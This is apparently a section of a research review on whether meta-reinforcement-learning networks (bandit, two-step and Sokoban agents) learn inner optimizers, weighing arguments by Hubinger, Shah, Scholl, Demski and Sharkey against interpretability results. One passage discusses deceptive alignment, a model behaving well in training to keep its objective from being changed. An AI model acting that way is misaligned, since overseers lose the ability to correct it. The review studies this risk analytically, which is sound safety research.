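The support for the second premise comes from *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, in which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) called the second algorithm an "emergent effect" and the conditions "sufficient" to produce it. "Sufficient" is too strong for real training runs, since most of their picture-task networks never reached top performance, but Scholl's argument only requires the effect to be common.

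The last step, from a learning algorithm to an optimizer, is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues count the usual training algorithms as optimizers because these search through possible weights, but not everything that learns performs a search. An agent that adds one to a tally after each win learns which arm is better without having a set of candidates to search through.

Scholl also argued that if dopamine-driven learning shapes the prefrontal cortex in the way the DeepMind group proposed, and if the prefrontal cortex carries out searches, then the brain, the one generally capable learner we know of, already contains a learned searcher. The artificial networks may differ from it mainly in scale. This is an argument about what larger systems might do, so someone could accept it and still think that a network of 48 units was not searching.

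### How common the conditions are

Lee Sharkey extended the case in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), published by an AI safety company. He treated RL² as learned optimization by definition and asked when it should appear. He listed four conditions, each with its own job:

- Some observations correlate with reward, so the agent can learn to tell whether it is getting closer to something valuable.
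- Some observations correlate with the agent's past actions, so it can learn which of those actions helped.
- A memory persists through time, so the agent can refine its picture of the current task.
- The agent trains on a distribution of tasks. With only one task, a fixed sequence of actions would do.

Sharkey argues that these conditions are ordinary in reinforcement learning. In most games and robotics problems, the agent can see the effects of its actions, and reward comes from particular visible states. Useful agents tend to need memory because they rarely see everything relevant at once. Even a feedforward network can sometimes use its surroundings as memory, though this is harder to learn.

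He made an exception for bandit tasks, since nothing in a bandit agent's surroundings shows whether it is doing well. This slightly complicates using the early experiments as evidence, because many of them were bandit tasks. Those experiments worked because the researchers gave the agent its reward as an input. In a maze with a visible target, the agent may not need that input.

The generality of the conclusion depends most on what counts as a distribution of tasks. Sharkey argued that "solve this maze" is already a distribution if the starting position is random. He said the same holds if the agent's hidden state is randomly initialized or it chooses its actions partly at random, because it must then cope with many possible pasts. He admitted that this was somewhat pedantic and that it blurs the line between RL² and an agent merely adapting during a task.

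That concession means the finding no longer tells us much about danger. If an agent that copes with two starting positions in one maze has learned to optimize, then so has almost every reinforcement learning agent, as his title says. Sharkey seems to have recognized this, since he wrote that the real concern was agents that had learned to search or plan, not RL² itself.

### Why varied tasks might favour optimization inside the model

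Hubinger and colleagues argued more directly that some training would favour search. They measured optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Outer training can use its bits to tune the network's behaviour directly, or to build a network that does some optimizing of its own when given a task.

Suppose there are $N$ kinds of task instance, each needing a completely different policy. Outer training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a network that applies $x$ bits of optimization to each instance costs $f(x)$ of them, and the rest go into direct tuning, spread evenly over the $N$ instances. If outer training picks the $x$ that gives each instance the most optimization in total, then

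$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } P - f(x) \geq 0.$$

As $N$ grows, the fraction shrinks because direct tuning has to cover more cases, but the $x$ at the end stays the same because the network applies all of its own optimization to each instance.

The 2019 paper does not specify $f$. If, for illustration, $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, each further bit of inner optimization uses more of $P$ than the last.

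| Task instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Direct tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total if $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With one instance, inner optimization is hardly worth having. With 100, outer training should put everything into it.

The result depends on how many bits inner optimization requires, though. Suppose that it does nothing until outer training has put 600 bits into it, that each further bit yields one useful bit, and that the network can apply at most 20 useful bits because it computes so little at each step. For 10 instances, the best total with inner optimization is $(1{,}000 - 620)/10 + 20 = 58$, which is worse than the 100 available without it. For 50 instances, inner optimization gives the higher total, 27.6 against 20. With a budget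 of 500 bits, inner optimization never appears, however varied the tasks are.

It is realistic to assume that a learned optimizer needs a lot of training before it helps. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may miss an algorithm that helps only once most of it is in place. They also thought that recurrent networks were more likely than simpler ones to become mesa-optimizers, since they can carry intermediate results from one time step to the next. But they expected direct tuning to account for most of the improvement in performance wherever developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it. They called the formula a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

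One of those assumptions fails for the bandits. The tasks don't need different policies, even though $N$ looks enormous because no two tasks drawn from a continuous range have the same payoffs. A single rule that turns counts of wins and losses into a choice of arm works for all of them, and outer training can tune that rule directly. In this respect a two-armed bandit is closer to tic-tac-toe, which the 2019 paper gives as a game that needs no search, than to chess. The argument based on $N$ is stronger for mazes, where the right route differs from one layout to the next.

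In the 2020 discussion, Hubinger gave a simpler reason to expect adaptation inside the network. Outer training can only change the weights after the network has acted and received its reward. If a good second choice depends on the first result, something has to use that result before the second choice. One critic objected that a training algorithm could update the weights after every step. It could, but gradient steps are small and are not guaranteed to move the agent's beliefs in the right direction. After one win on an untried arm, the estimated payoff should jump from 0.5 to 0.67, and a hidden state can make that jump at once. This argument explains why a learner appears in the activations, but it doesn't imply that the learner searches.

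### Results that theory already predicts

Shah's objection starts from the partially observable problem, in which the agent cannot see which task it faces.

1. When a relevant fact is hidden, the best policy depends on the history of observations.
2. Outer training favours policies that earn more reward.
3. A network that trains successfully on bandit tasks will therefore try the arms and then settle on the better one, whether or not it contains a search.
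4. Watching it do so gives no reason to think that it contains one.

He compared the bandit network to a Pong-playing network that moves the paddle according to the ball's position. Both respond to what they observe. The bandit network's observations are past rewards, and researchers call rules for bandits "learning algorithms" by convention.

Bayes' rule makes the last step precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the trained network searches internally, and $E$ the observation that it keeps improving with frozen weights. Then

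$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

The middle term is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in $H$ and gives the improvement a probability of 0.99 if the network searches and 0.97 if it follows a fixed rule. The ratio is about 1.02, so seeing the improvement raises their credence to 20.3%.

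Nevan Wichers gave an example of how simple such a rule could be. With 90% probability, the agent picks the picture that brought the most reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise it picks at random. The agent doesn't consider plans or score outcomes.

An even cruder rule makes the same point in the two-armed bandit. Stay with an arm after a win and switch after a loss. If the payoff probabilities are $p$ and $q$, the long-run share of wins is

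$$1 - \frac{2(1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)+(1-q)}.$$

Averaged over independent uniform payoffs, the rule wins 50% of first pulls, 58% of second pulls and about 59% in the long run. It therefore "keeps learning" with fixed weights, even though it only has to remember its last pull.

The trained networks did better than that. A defender of the DeepMind reading replied that a play-the-winner rule would need only a unit or so of memory, whereas many of the networks' units changed with experience, as expected if they were tracking the evidence a Bayesian would use. This is a good argument against Wichers's rule, but it doesn't show that the networks were searching, because a network can keep accurate counts and convert them into choices through a mapping learned during training.

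Shah also considered a looser definition of "mesa-optimization", under which a trained policy only has to learn without gradient descent. He could not see how a generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning could fail to qualify, since it would have to learn quickly while running. He saw no definition under which the experiments should change anyone's mind much, because the looser hypothesis was almost certain before anyone trained a bandit network and the experiments are barely relevant to the stricter one.

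He accepted that the networks had learned a learning algorithm and that the learning took place in the activations, but he complained about readers who treated this as important news.

### Surprise and evidence

Scholl's best reply was that the result had surprised the researchers. Most of the 2018 paper's authors were neuroscientists by training, but nearly all had published in machine learning before, and it was hard to believe they had overlooked basic theory. Shah conceded that he could not explain their surprise, and that it counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists.

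The record is mixed on how surprised the researchers were. Botvinick described the first observation as almost magical. But by 2016, Wang and colleagues presented their work as a deliberate extension of Hochreiter's experiments and wrote that they had "anticipated" the one-shot learning in the picture task. Duan and colleagues did not claim to be surprised.

A result can be surprising without being evidence for a particular hypothesis. Theory describes the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that outer training will find it. Suppose an expert gave training a 30% chance of success, whether or not the successful network would search. Success would be a surprise, but the likelihood ratio would be 0.3 divided by 0.3, which is 1. The expert should therefore become more confident in the training method, but not more confident that it produces searchers.

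The experiments could still teach something to people who had not worked through the theory, as several people argued in their defence in 2020. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that the network was searching, and only a 25% chance that it would improve if it was not. With a likelihood ratio of about four, seeing the improvement would raise the reader's 20% to roughly 50%. Once Shah explains that simple rules improve too, the reader should reverse most of that shift. The reader can still keep the correct belief that a network with fixed weights can adapt to a new task, along with whatever follows from it.

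Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, first wrote that the result was significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems. He then revised this to a small amount of evidence, but said that thinking the matter through had still made him expect misaligned learned optimizers much more than before. Both statements can be reasonable, because an experiment that is weak evidence can still prompt an argument that justifies a change of mind.

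### Search and control

Demski also tried to identify the kind of optimization at issue. He had earlier distinguished selection, or search, from control. A search process can examine many candidates, compare them and keep the best. A chess program does this when it considers a move, scores the position that would follow, and goes back to consider another. A controller acts directly on the world and has only one attempt. A thermostat, for example, steers a room towards a temperature without comparing possible futures.

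The distinction helps with one of Scholl's examples. He found it hard to imagine how the maze agent in the RL² paper could find targets so reliably without searching for them. The agent plainly does search in the everyday sense, by walking down corridors until it sees the target. But each step takes time and reduces its reward, and the agent cannot undo it, so seen from outside, this is control. To meet the 2019 definition, the network would also have to compare possible routes internally before choosing one, and path lengths alone can't show whether it does.

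Scholl also cited the two-step task as a test for look-ahead planning. He credited it to the OpenAI group, but it came from the 2016 DeepMind paper by Wang and colleagues, who had cautioned that the network's choices could have other explanations.

Demski thought the reinforcement learning results seriously challenged the idea that a controller is safe because, like a thermostat, it does not form plans about its owners. A system that runs a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and find new ways of getting reward, even if it never searches through plans. He called such systems mesa-learners. "Mesa-learner" fits the networks' demonstrated behavior better than "mesa-optimizer" does, but it leaves open how far their learning extends.

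### Locating a task and learning one

On the question of how far it extends, Demski borrowed another distinction from a debate about the language model GPT-3. A model that sees two worked sums and then does a third correctly may have learned addition from the examples, or it may have already known addition and used the examples only to recognize that the text called for it. The second case is called locating the task, and it is a smaller achievement than learning it.

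Demski doubted that the boundary was sharp, and used the weather to show why. A model that has learned that rain always lasts two days will predict a second wet day after a first, and nobody would call that learning on the spot. If wet spells vary in length, and a long spell makes further rain more likely, the model's predictions keep improving as it sees more rain. If the pattern itself changes from month to month, sometimes alternating and sometimes repeating in longer cycles, a good enough model has to adapt to so many patterns that it resembles a general learning algorithm, but no new agent has to appear inside it at any stage.

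The recurrent networks fall at different points on this range. In the medium family of linked bandits, arm A paid off with probability 0.75 or 0.25, so there were only two possible tasks. Each win on A multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by three, and each loss divides them by three. After three wins and a loss, the odds are nine to one. Tracking this one number is enough to identify the task, so "learning" seems too strong a word for it.

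The random decision problems are harder to describe that way. Each had 50 combinations of state and action, and each combination had an average reward and nine free transition probabilities, which makes 500 unknown numbers. (Duan and colleagues give 140, without showing how they counted.) No network could hold a list of such problems and pick out the current one. Still, training had already given the network information about the kind of problem it would face, how the numbers were distributed, and how long it would have. The experiments therefore show that the network could learn new tasks within a family it had trained on, but they don't show that it could learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

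### From learning to planning

Sharkey's own bridge from learning to planning is mathematical. Writing $\psi$ for the hidden facts that define the task and $h$ for the history so far, Conjecture's article describes the policy that RL² training approximates as

$$P(a \mid h) = \int P(a \mid \psi, h)\, P(\psi \mid h)\, d\psi.$$

Here $P(\psi \mid h)$ is the agent's belief about which task it is in, and $P(a \mid \psi, h)$ is the probability that $a$ is the best action in that task. An agent could estimate the integral through a process that looks much like planning, in which it imagines a few likely tasks, works out the best action in each, and weights the answers by how likely each task is.

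However, the formula does not fit the networks trained on reward. In the eleven-armed bandit, one arm gives a small reward but reveals which of the others gives a reward of 5. An agent that already knew the task would always pull the arm that gives 5, so the integral assigns the informative arm a probability of zero. Yet the trained network pulled the informative arm first. The formula describes Thompson sampling, which does not account for the value of gaining information.

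A correct formula for the Bayes-optimal policy would strengthen Sharkey's case in one way, because computing it directly requires looking several steps ahead. The formula scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of acting well later with improved beliefs. But a formula that defines the best policy doesn't determine how a network chooses its actions. After enough training, a network can go straight from "no information yet" to "pull the informative arm" with no look-ahead. Sharkey acknowledged that agents might learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once, and he called his grounds for expecting planning "only weak indications". His other grounds were behavioural signs of planning in some trained agents and the prefrontal cortex's role in human planning.

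### The closest case, still undetermined

Scholl found it hard to reconcile the 2019 paper's "closest" with what Hubinger said in 2020, that the experiments were not evidence about the networks' internal structure, and so not really evidence about mesa-optimization. Hubinger's reasoning has three parts:

1. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and different algorithms can produce the same behaviour.
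2. The published case for an inner learning algorithm rested mainly on behaviour.
3. So the networks might be mesa-optimizers, but the experiments had not settled it.

These networks can be the closest case to learned optimizers without being learned optimizers themselves. Researchers had trained them to do a job that people usually do with an optimization algorithm, and most other networks of the time were further from that.

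The 2019 paper is less consistent on this than Hubinger was. Its related-work section is cautious about the two 2016 papers, but in a footnote near the start, Hubinger and colleagues made the stronger claim that research such as RL² and the learned gradient-descent rule "demonstrate that optimization algorithms can be learned by RNNs". The footnote's main example of a network optimizer is TreeQN, whose designers built in a tree search that predicts and compares the results of different actions. Researchers therefore know about the search from TreeQN's design and don't have to infer it from its scores. They had no comparable knowledge of RL²'s mechanism, so the evidence supports the cautious wording.

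Hubinger and colleagues conceded that it would also be hard to say whether a given model was an optimizer, because the term had no general and precise definition and neural networks were hard to interpret. Small tasks make this harder. If a network stores an estimate for each of two arms and picks the larger, one could call that a search over two options scored by expected reward, or a comparison of two numbers. "Search" would be a far more natural word with 50 arms and several steps of look-ahead, but the working definition gives no threshold.

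### What counts as an episode

Another passage of the 2019 paper seems to contradict the RL² work. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network able to store state across episodes, and so do more long-term learning, was "completely hypothetical". But Duan and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had already kept a network's hidden state across episodes in 2016.

Both can be right if they use "episode" to mean different things. If an episode is one attempt at a maze, memory across episodes existed in 2016. Wang and colleagues instead used the word for the whole period over which outer training adds up reward, which makes an episode a full trial. RL² carried no memory from one trial to the next, so the 2019 sentence is correct under that definition. The 2019 paper does not specify which meaning it intends, but if "episode" has its ordinary meaning of one attempt at a task, the sentence is wrong.

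The difference matters for the most worrying case in the 2019 paper, a model that behaves well during training to keep its objective from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues argued that such a model would need an objective that extends across weight updates. In the bandit experiments, Duan and colleagues collected 250,000 steps for each update, or 2,500 trials of 100 pulls, so no memory lasted from one update to the next.

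In the picture task, however, the hidden state probably persisted through many weight changes within a trial. Wang and colleagues list training segments of 100 steps for trials of up to 3,600, and the usual version of their algorithm changes the weights after every segment. Even so, the researchers wiped the hidden state at the end of each trial, and outer training gave the network no credit for anything that happened in later trials.

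### Where the sides part

Scholl, Shah and Hubinger could agree on every number in the 2016 and 2018 papers and still disagree about what the networks compute and whether they have objectives. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out whether they hold tallies, beliefs or a comparison of possible futures. A network may also adapt very well without representing the goal it is adapting towards, in which case it has no mesa-objective to be misaligned.

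They also disagree about what the networks are useful for. If the results were predictable, as Shah argued, training another bandit network and watching it improve would teach a specialist little about learned optimizers. It might still be worth studying a network's internals, or changing its tasks to see what goal it pursues. Hubinger and colleagues focused on theory rather than examples in 2019, partly because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems and thought that producing it in current ones would require an artificial set-up. The recurrent networks were already trained in such a set-up, and they were small enough to train many times.

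## What computation the trained networks carry out

A network that tries both arms of a bandit and settles on the better one might be searching, by working out what each pull could lead to and comparing the results. It might instead keep a few running statistics, such as wins and losses, and turn them into a choice through a mapping that outer training fixed in advance. Or it might follow a rule of thumb that ignores some of the relevant evidence. Only search would clearly make it an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Total scores can't distinguish search from a fixed mapping, so the useful evidence comes from theory, the activations, and exactly how performance improves within a trial.

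### Why outer training favours Bayesian predictions

Ortega and colleagues argue that training filters its samples by Bayes' rule, which gives a reason to expect the trained networks to keep running statistics. The argument is easiest to make exact for a network that only makes predictions.

Suppose experimenters have two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. For each trial they pick a coin at random, don't reveal which, and flip it repeatedly. Before each flip the network outputs a probability of heads. Outer training penalizes the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up.

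In 1,000 such trials, about 500 begin with a head, 400 of them from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next flip is also a head in 320 + 20 = 340 of those 500, or 68%. If the network outputs $q$ after a single head, its average penalty on the next flip is

$$-0.68 \log q - 0.32 \log (1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.68$. Outer training therefore pushes the output towards 0.68, although nobody has told the network that there are two coins.

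Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the probability that this is the first coin is 0.8, and $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. In general, if $M$ is the task and $x_{<t}$ the observations so far, the best prediction is a mixture over tasks:

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t}).$$

Each possible task implies a prediction, and the mixture averages these predictions, weighting each by how probable its task now is. The formula is fixed, but the probability it gives for heads rises from 0.5 before any flip to 0.68 after one head and 0.76 after two. Ortega and colleagues show that this mixture minimizes the average penalty for any family of tasks. The result assumes many training samples, a network that can represent the mixture, and training that reaches the minimum.

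Because the weights are fixed, histories that require different predictions must lead to different hidden states. With the two coins, each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the hidden state only has to encode the number of heads minus the number of tails. If the coin's bias can be anything between 0 and 1, the hidden state has to encode both counts.

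The argument does not require the reverse, that histories calling for the same prediction be stored the same way. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads call for the same prediction, but the network may still store them differently. Sequences of up to ten flips have 2,047 possible histories but only 66 possible pairs of counts, and the number of histories a network stores distinctly could in principle be anywhere from 66 to 2,047.

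Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips from coins of unknown bias. They plotted the network's memory along its two directions of greatest variation, and the points formed a triangular lattice much like the one that pairs of head and tail counts would form. They warned that training does not force the network to use the smallest possible set of states, and that runs with different starting weights can produce different sets. The network's behavior on sequences longer than those it trained on depends on how well it happens to generalize.

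### How look-ahead can happen during training

In a bandit task, outer training rewards choices instead of predictions. Write $n$ for the tallies of wins and losses so far and $n'$ for the tallies after the next pull. The value of pulling arm $a$ is

$$Q(a \mid n) = \sum_r P(r \mid a, n)\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid n') \right],$$

with $Q = 0$ once no pulls remain. Computed directly, this is a search. To score one pull, the agent has to consider each possible result, the best pull after that result, and so on to the end of the trial.

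A small case shows why the look-ahead matters. Let arm A pay with a known probability of 0.55, and let arm B's probability be unknown and uniform between 0 and 1. Two pulls remain and there is no discounting. Taking A twice wins 1.10 on average. Trying B first wins 0.5 on the first pull. After a win, the estimate for B rises to 0.667 and the agent stays with it, and after a loss the agent goes to A. The total is

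$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

So B is the better first pull, although A would be better if only one pull remained.

An agent could calculate that it should try B when two pulls are left. A network can also learn this by trial and error, because training trials that open with B yield slightly more reward than trials that open with A. The network then only has to store the response, without repeating the calculation. Ortega and colleagues call this amortization, because outer training does the heavy computation beforehand and the trained network reuses the result.

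The example also suggests why training often stops short of the optimum. The two openings differ by about 0.008 wins, and single trials vary so much that it would take roughly 15,000 trials of each opening for this difference to equal one standard error.

The algorithm a network learns depends on the training signal as well as the tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe two training recipes. Training the network to imitate an expert who knows the current task yields Thompson sampling, and training it on reward yields the Bayes-optimal policy. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that reward-trained agents are indifferent to risk and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were. It also describes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to both risk and unfamiliarity. Meta-RL therefore has no single inner algorithm, even though all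 of these agents adapt through memory with fixed weights.

### Comparing networks with a Bayesian tally

The theory describes the best possible network. To see what real ones do, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained LSTMs on 14 tasks whose exact Bayesian solution can be computed. (Mikulik also co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization.) Ten of the tasks were prediction tasks, with coins, three-sided dice and continuous quantities, and four were two-armed bandits. Every trial had 20 steps. For prediction, the LSTM layer had 32 units and training ran for 10 million steps. For bandits, it had 256 units and training ran for 100 million steps. Each task had ten separate training runs.

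The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and in the bandit tasks the two kinds of agent earned about the same reward. The networks still performed well when Mikulik and colleagues extended the trials from 20 steps to 30. Separate runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

For the internal comparison they borrowed an idea from computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a consistent way of translating the second machine's states into the first's, so that the translated states change in the same way and produce the same outputs. If each can simulate the other, the two are computationally equivalent. Mikulik and colleagues tested an approximate version:

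1. They fed both agents the same inputs, so that the two histories matched exactly.
2. They compressed the network's hidden state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian agent's statistics had, which was between two and four.
3. They trained a separate small network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new trials, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when the receiving agent acted from a translated state.

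Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent produced almost no error in states or outputs. In the other direction, the translated states were usually close, but in some tasks the network's outputs from those states had noticeable errors. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network keeps more distinct states than the task requires. For example, the Bayesian agent has one state for two heads and a tail in any order, but the network may have several, in which case no single translation is right for all of them.

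The successful translation, from the network's state to the tallies, is weaker evidence than it looks. Untrained networks often had equally low state error in the bandit tasks. A large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different point in memory, so a good enough translator can recover the tallies from it. A few dimensions captured most of the hidden state's variation both after training (88% to 97%) and before it (93% to 98%), so this finding does little to separate trained from untrained networks. Any network that remembered its whole history and acted well, by whatever method, should pass this half of the test. The experiment adds to the behavioural match by showing that the state space came to look like the Bayesian one only after training, and that the reverse translation partly succeeded.

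The test alone also can't rule out search, because a network that stored tallies and then searched from them would pass too. But the architecture makes search unlikely. The network makes one pass per pull through an encoding layer, an LSTM layer and a decoding layer, while evaluating the formula for $Q$ directly would take a nested stage for every remaining pull. A network could spread some of that work over several pulls, but it has little capacity to do so, and amortization explains the choices without search.

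Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the same two-way test to a wider range of tasks. In one, the agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one (a reward of −100) and treasure behind the other (+10). Before choosing, it can listen for a noisy clue (−1). The researchers compared standard RL² with a version in which one part of the network is trained only to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and a second part learns to act from the first part's summary.

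Both versions could reach optimal policies, but the predictive version's internal states were consistently closer to the Bayesian ones. In a variant of DeepMind's eleven-armed bandit, standard RL² struggled to learn the policy. Wang and colleagues' network had solved their own version of the task, but Kuo and colleagues say that theirs is harder because it leaves out some structured feedback. So a network trained on reward alone may act on the right information without storing it in the tidy form that theory suggests, because training rewards only good choices and any hidden state that supports them is sufficient.

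### What the two-step networks were doing

DeepMind's networks behaved like a model-based learner in the two-step task, where the agent must track which of two states is currently more rewarding. This was the most suggestive behavioural evidence for planning, but two later analyses by Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar, the second with Marcus Benna, explain it differently.

Two different algorithms can produce similar choices. A model-based learner stores a value for each state, updates the values in response to rewards, and combines them with the transition probabilities to score each action. A latent-state learner stores only the probability that S1 is the rich state, meaning the one more likely to give a reward, and uses it to choose an action. It treats a reward in S1 and a missing reward in S2 as the same evidence. If the rich state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other state with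 probability 0.1, either observation multiplies the odds that S1 is rich by nine.

Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted both kinds of model to the networks' choices. Both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' probabilities for individual choices. The networks' activations fell into groups according to which state the agent had just reached and whether it had been rewarded. Within each group, the activations lay along a curve, and the position on the curve roughly gave the probability of each action. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state pattern.

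Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) developed a more general method in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They fitted networks of one to four units to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice. These networks often predicted the choices better than classical psychological models did, and they are small enough that their dynamics can be plotted. A one-unit network's whole learning rule fits on one graph, which plots the change in $L$, the log odds of choosing A1 over A2, against the current value of $L$, with a separate curve for each kind of outcome.

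They then drew the same graph for a separate recurrent network, which was trained by meta-RL to maximize reward in the two-step task, whereas the tiny networks had learned to imitate animals. Its curves resembled those of a Bayesian agent with a single belief, not those of a model-based learner. The curves also differed from those of animals doing the same task, which is a problem for using such networks as a model of the brain.

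The trained network matched an exact Bayesian agent only approximately. For a given preference and outcome, an exact Bayesian agent always changes its preference by the same amount. The network's change also varied slightly with what had happened earlier, so each curve split into several parallel lines. Li and colleagues call this a history effect. It is consistent with what Mikulik and colleagues found using a different method, that the hidden state keeps information about the past that an ideal learner would discard. Before training had converged, the network's representations differed substantially from every cognitive model Li and colleagues knew of, so a partly trained network may be running an algorithm that no one has described.

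These results support the suspicion that Wang and colleagues had voiced in 2016, that a network could produce these choices without planning.

### Learning curves unlike gradient descent's

A network might also run a small version of gradient descent in its activations, adjusting an internal model step by step to reduce an internal error. Such a network would contain an optimizer as defined by Hubinger and colleagues, who count gradient descent as one. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, tested for signs of this by comparing the order in which two systems learn the parts of a task. One was a network learning a single task by ordinary gradient descent, and the other was an LSTM with 64 hidden units, already trained on a family of such tasks and now learning a new one with fixed weights.

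The first family of tasks was linear regression, in which the system must learn a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns the strongly stretched directions first. The second family was curves made by adding five sine waves. Gradient descent learns the low-frequency waves first. The third was a bandit with five contexts and five actions. Each context had its own correct action, which was rewarded with probability 0.8, while the others were rewarded with probability 0.2. In ordinary reinforcement learning on this task, improving in one context interferes with learning in the others.

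| Task family | Comparison | Gradient descent | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | a direction stretched 50 times less | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Sums of sine waves | fifth frequency against first | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Bandit with contexts | last context learned against first | about 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

The LSTM was also about a thousand times faster overall in the regression task, but the order of learning is more informative. It learned nearly everything at once, as did an explicit Bayesian calculation in both regression families. Rabinowitz trained the same kind of LSTM on a single regression task to check that the difference didn't come from the architecture, and it learned in the staggered order, as other networks do.

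The trained LSTM learned quickly because it had specialized in the kind of task it was trained on. When Rabinowitz gave it matrices that stretched their inputs more than about 95% of the training matrices did, it increasingly underestimated the stretch. Another LSTM, trained only on curves made of the three faster waves, did not fit the two slower ones at all, though gradient descent would have learned them eventually.

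This is good evidence against plain gradient descent as the inner algorithm in these tasks, though it doesn't rule out every iterative method. Newton's method, for example, also learns strongly and weakly stretched directions together, because it rescales each step by the curvature of the error. But the sharp failures outside the training range are better explained by a network that has learned a particular prior than by one that runs a general-purpose optimizer.

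In two of these three families, and in ten of Mikulik and colleagues' 14 tasks, the networks were trained on correct answers instead of rewards, which could affect the computation they learn. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on a single decision task by both methods. Networks trained on correct answers almost always settled into steady patterns of activity while they processed the stimulus, whereas those trained on reward often fell into sustained oscillations. Those networks were not meta-learners, but the result is a reason to give evidence from the bandit and two-step tasks more weight than evidence from the coin tasks.

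### Rules of thumb under a tight budget

So far the evidence favours running statistics. But the networks in these studies had plenty of capacity and long training, and a more constrained network might settle for less. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, varied the constraint deliberately. They trained recurrent networks on a two-armed bandit with ten pulls per trial and continuous rewards, and charged each network for the complexity of its weights. Training maximized

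$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{X}, \theta)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term rewards accurate estimates of future reward. The second measures how far the distribution $q$ over the network's weights has moved from a starting distribution $p$ that favours very simple functions. A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes every departure from simplicity, so the weights can hold less information even though the number of units stays the same.

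To find out which strategy a network had learned, Binz and Endres modelled its choices with three quantities:

$$P(\text{first arm}) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\, RU + w_3\, \frac{V}{TU}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the difference between the two arms' estimated payoffs, $RU$ is how much more uncertain one estimate is than the other, and $TU$ is the total uncertainty. The function $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. A value-based rule uses only $V$, UCB also uses $RU$, and Thompson sampling uses $V/TU$.

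Under the tightest constraint, the networks behaved much like the simple value-based rule. As Binz and Endres loosened the constraint over six settings, regret fell steadily and the networks' choices became more like those of an unconstrained network. They also compared the networks with 44 people who had played the same kind of bandit. The family of constrained networks explained the choices of 42 of them much better than the value-based rule did, and the best-matching setting varied from person to person.

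Rules of thumb and full Bayesian tallies are therefore the ends of a range, and the same architecture and tasks can produce networks at many points along it. Even the simplest of these rules uses some estimate of each arm's payoff, so it still maps statistics to choices but uses fewer of them. The regression describes choices and not activations, but look-ahead isn't needed to explain any of the results. If anything, a tight budget should make a search procedure harder to implement.

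### Agents that did learn to plan

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a network that searches comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may be lost. Thinking ahead helps in a way that it doesn't with two slot machines, because a move that looks harmless can ruin a level many moves before the player would notice.

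In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search routine. The main version had three stacked layers of convolutional LSTM, an LSTM whose memory is a grid that can match the board, and it ran through the stack three times before each move. It solved nearly all unseen levels of ordinary difficulty and did better than networks with a built-in structure for planning. The trained network solved more of the difficult levels when it was given extra computing steps before its first move.

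The network's improvement when given extra time in front of an unchanged board suggested that it was planning, since a fixed reflex would not improve. But a network that simply takes a while to settle on an answer would also improve, so the result did not establish planning. Later researchers looked for the plans themselves.

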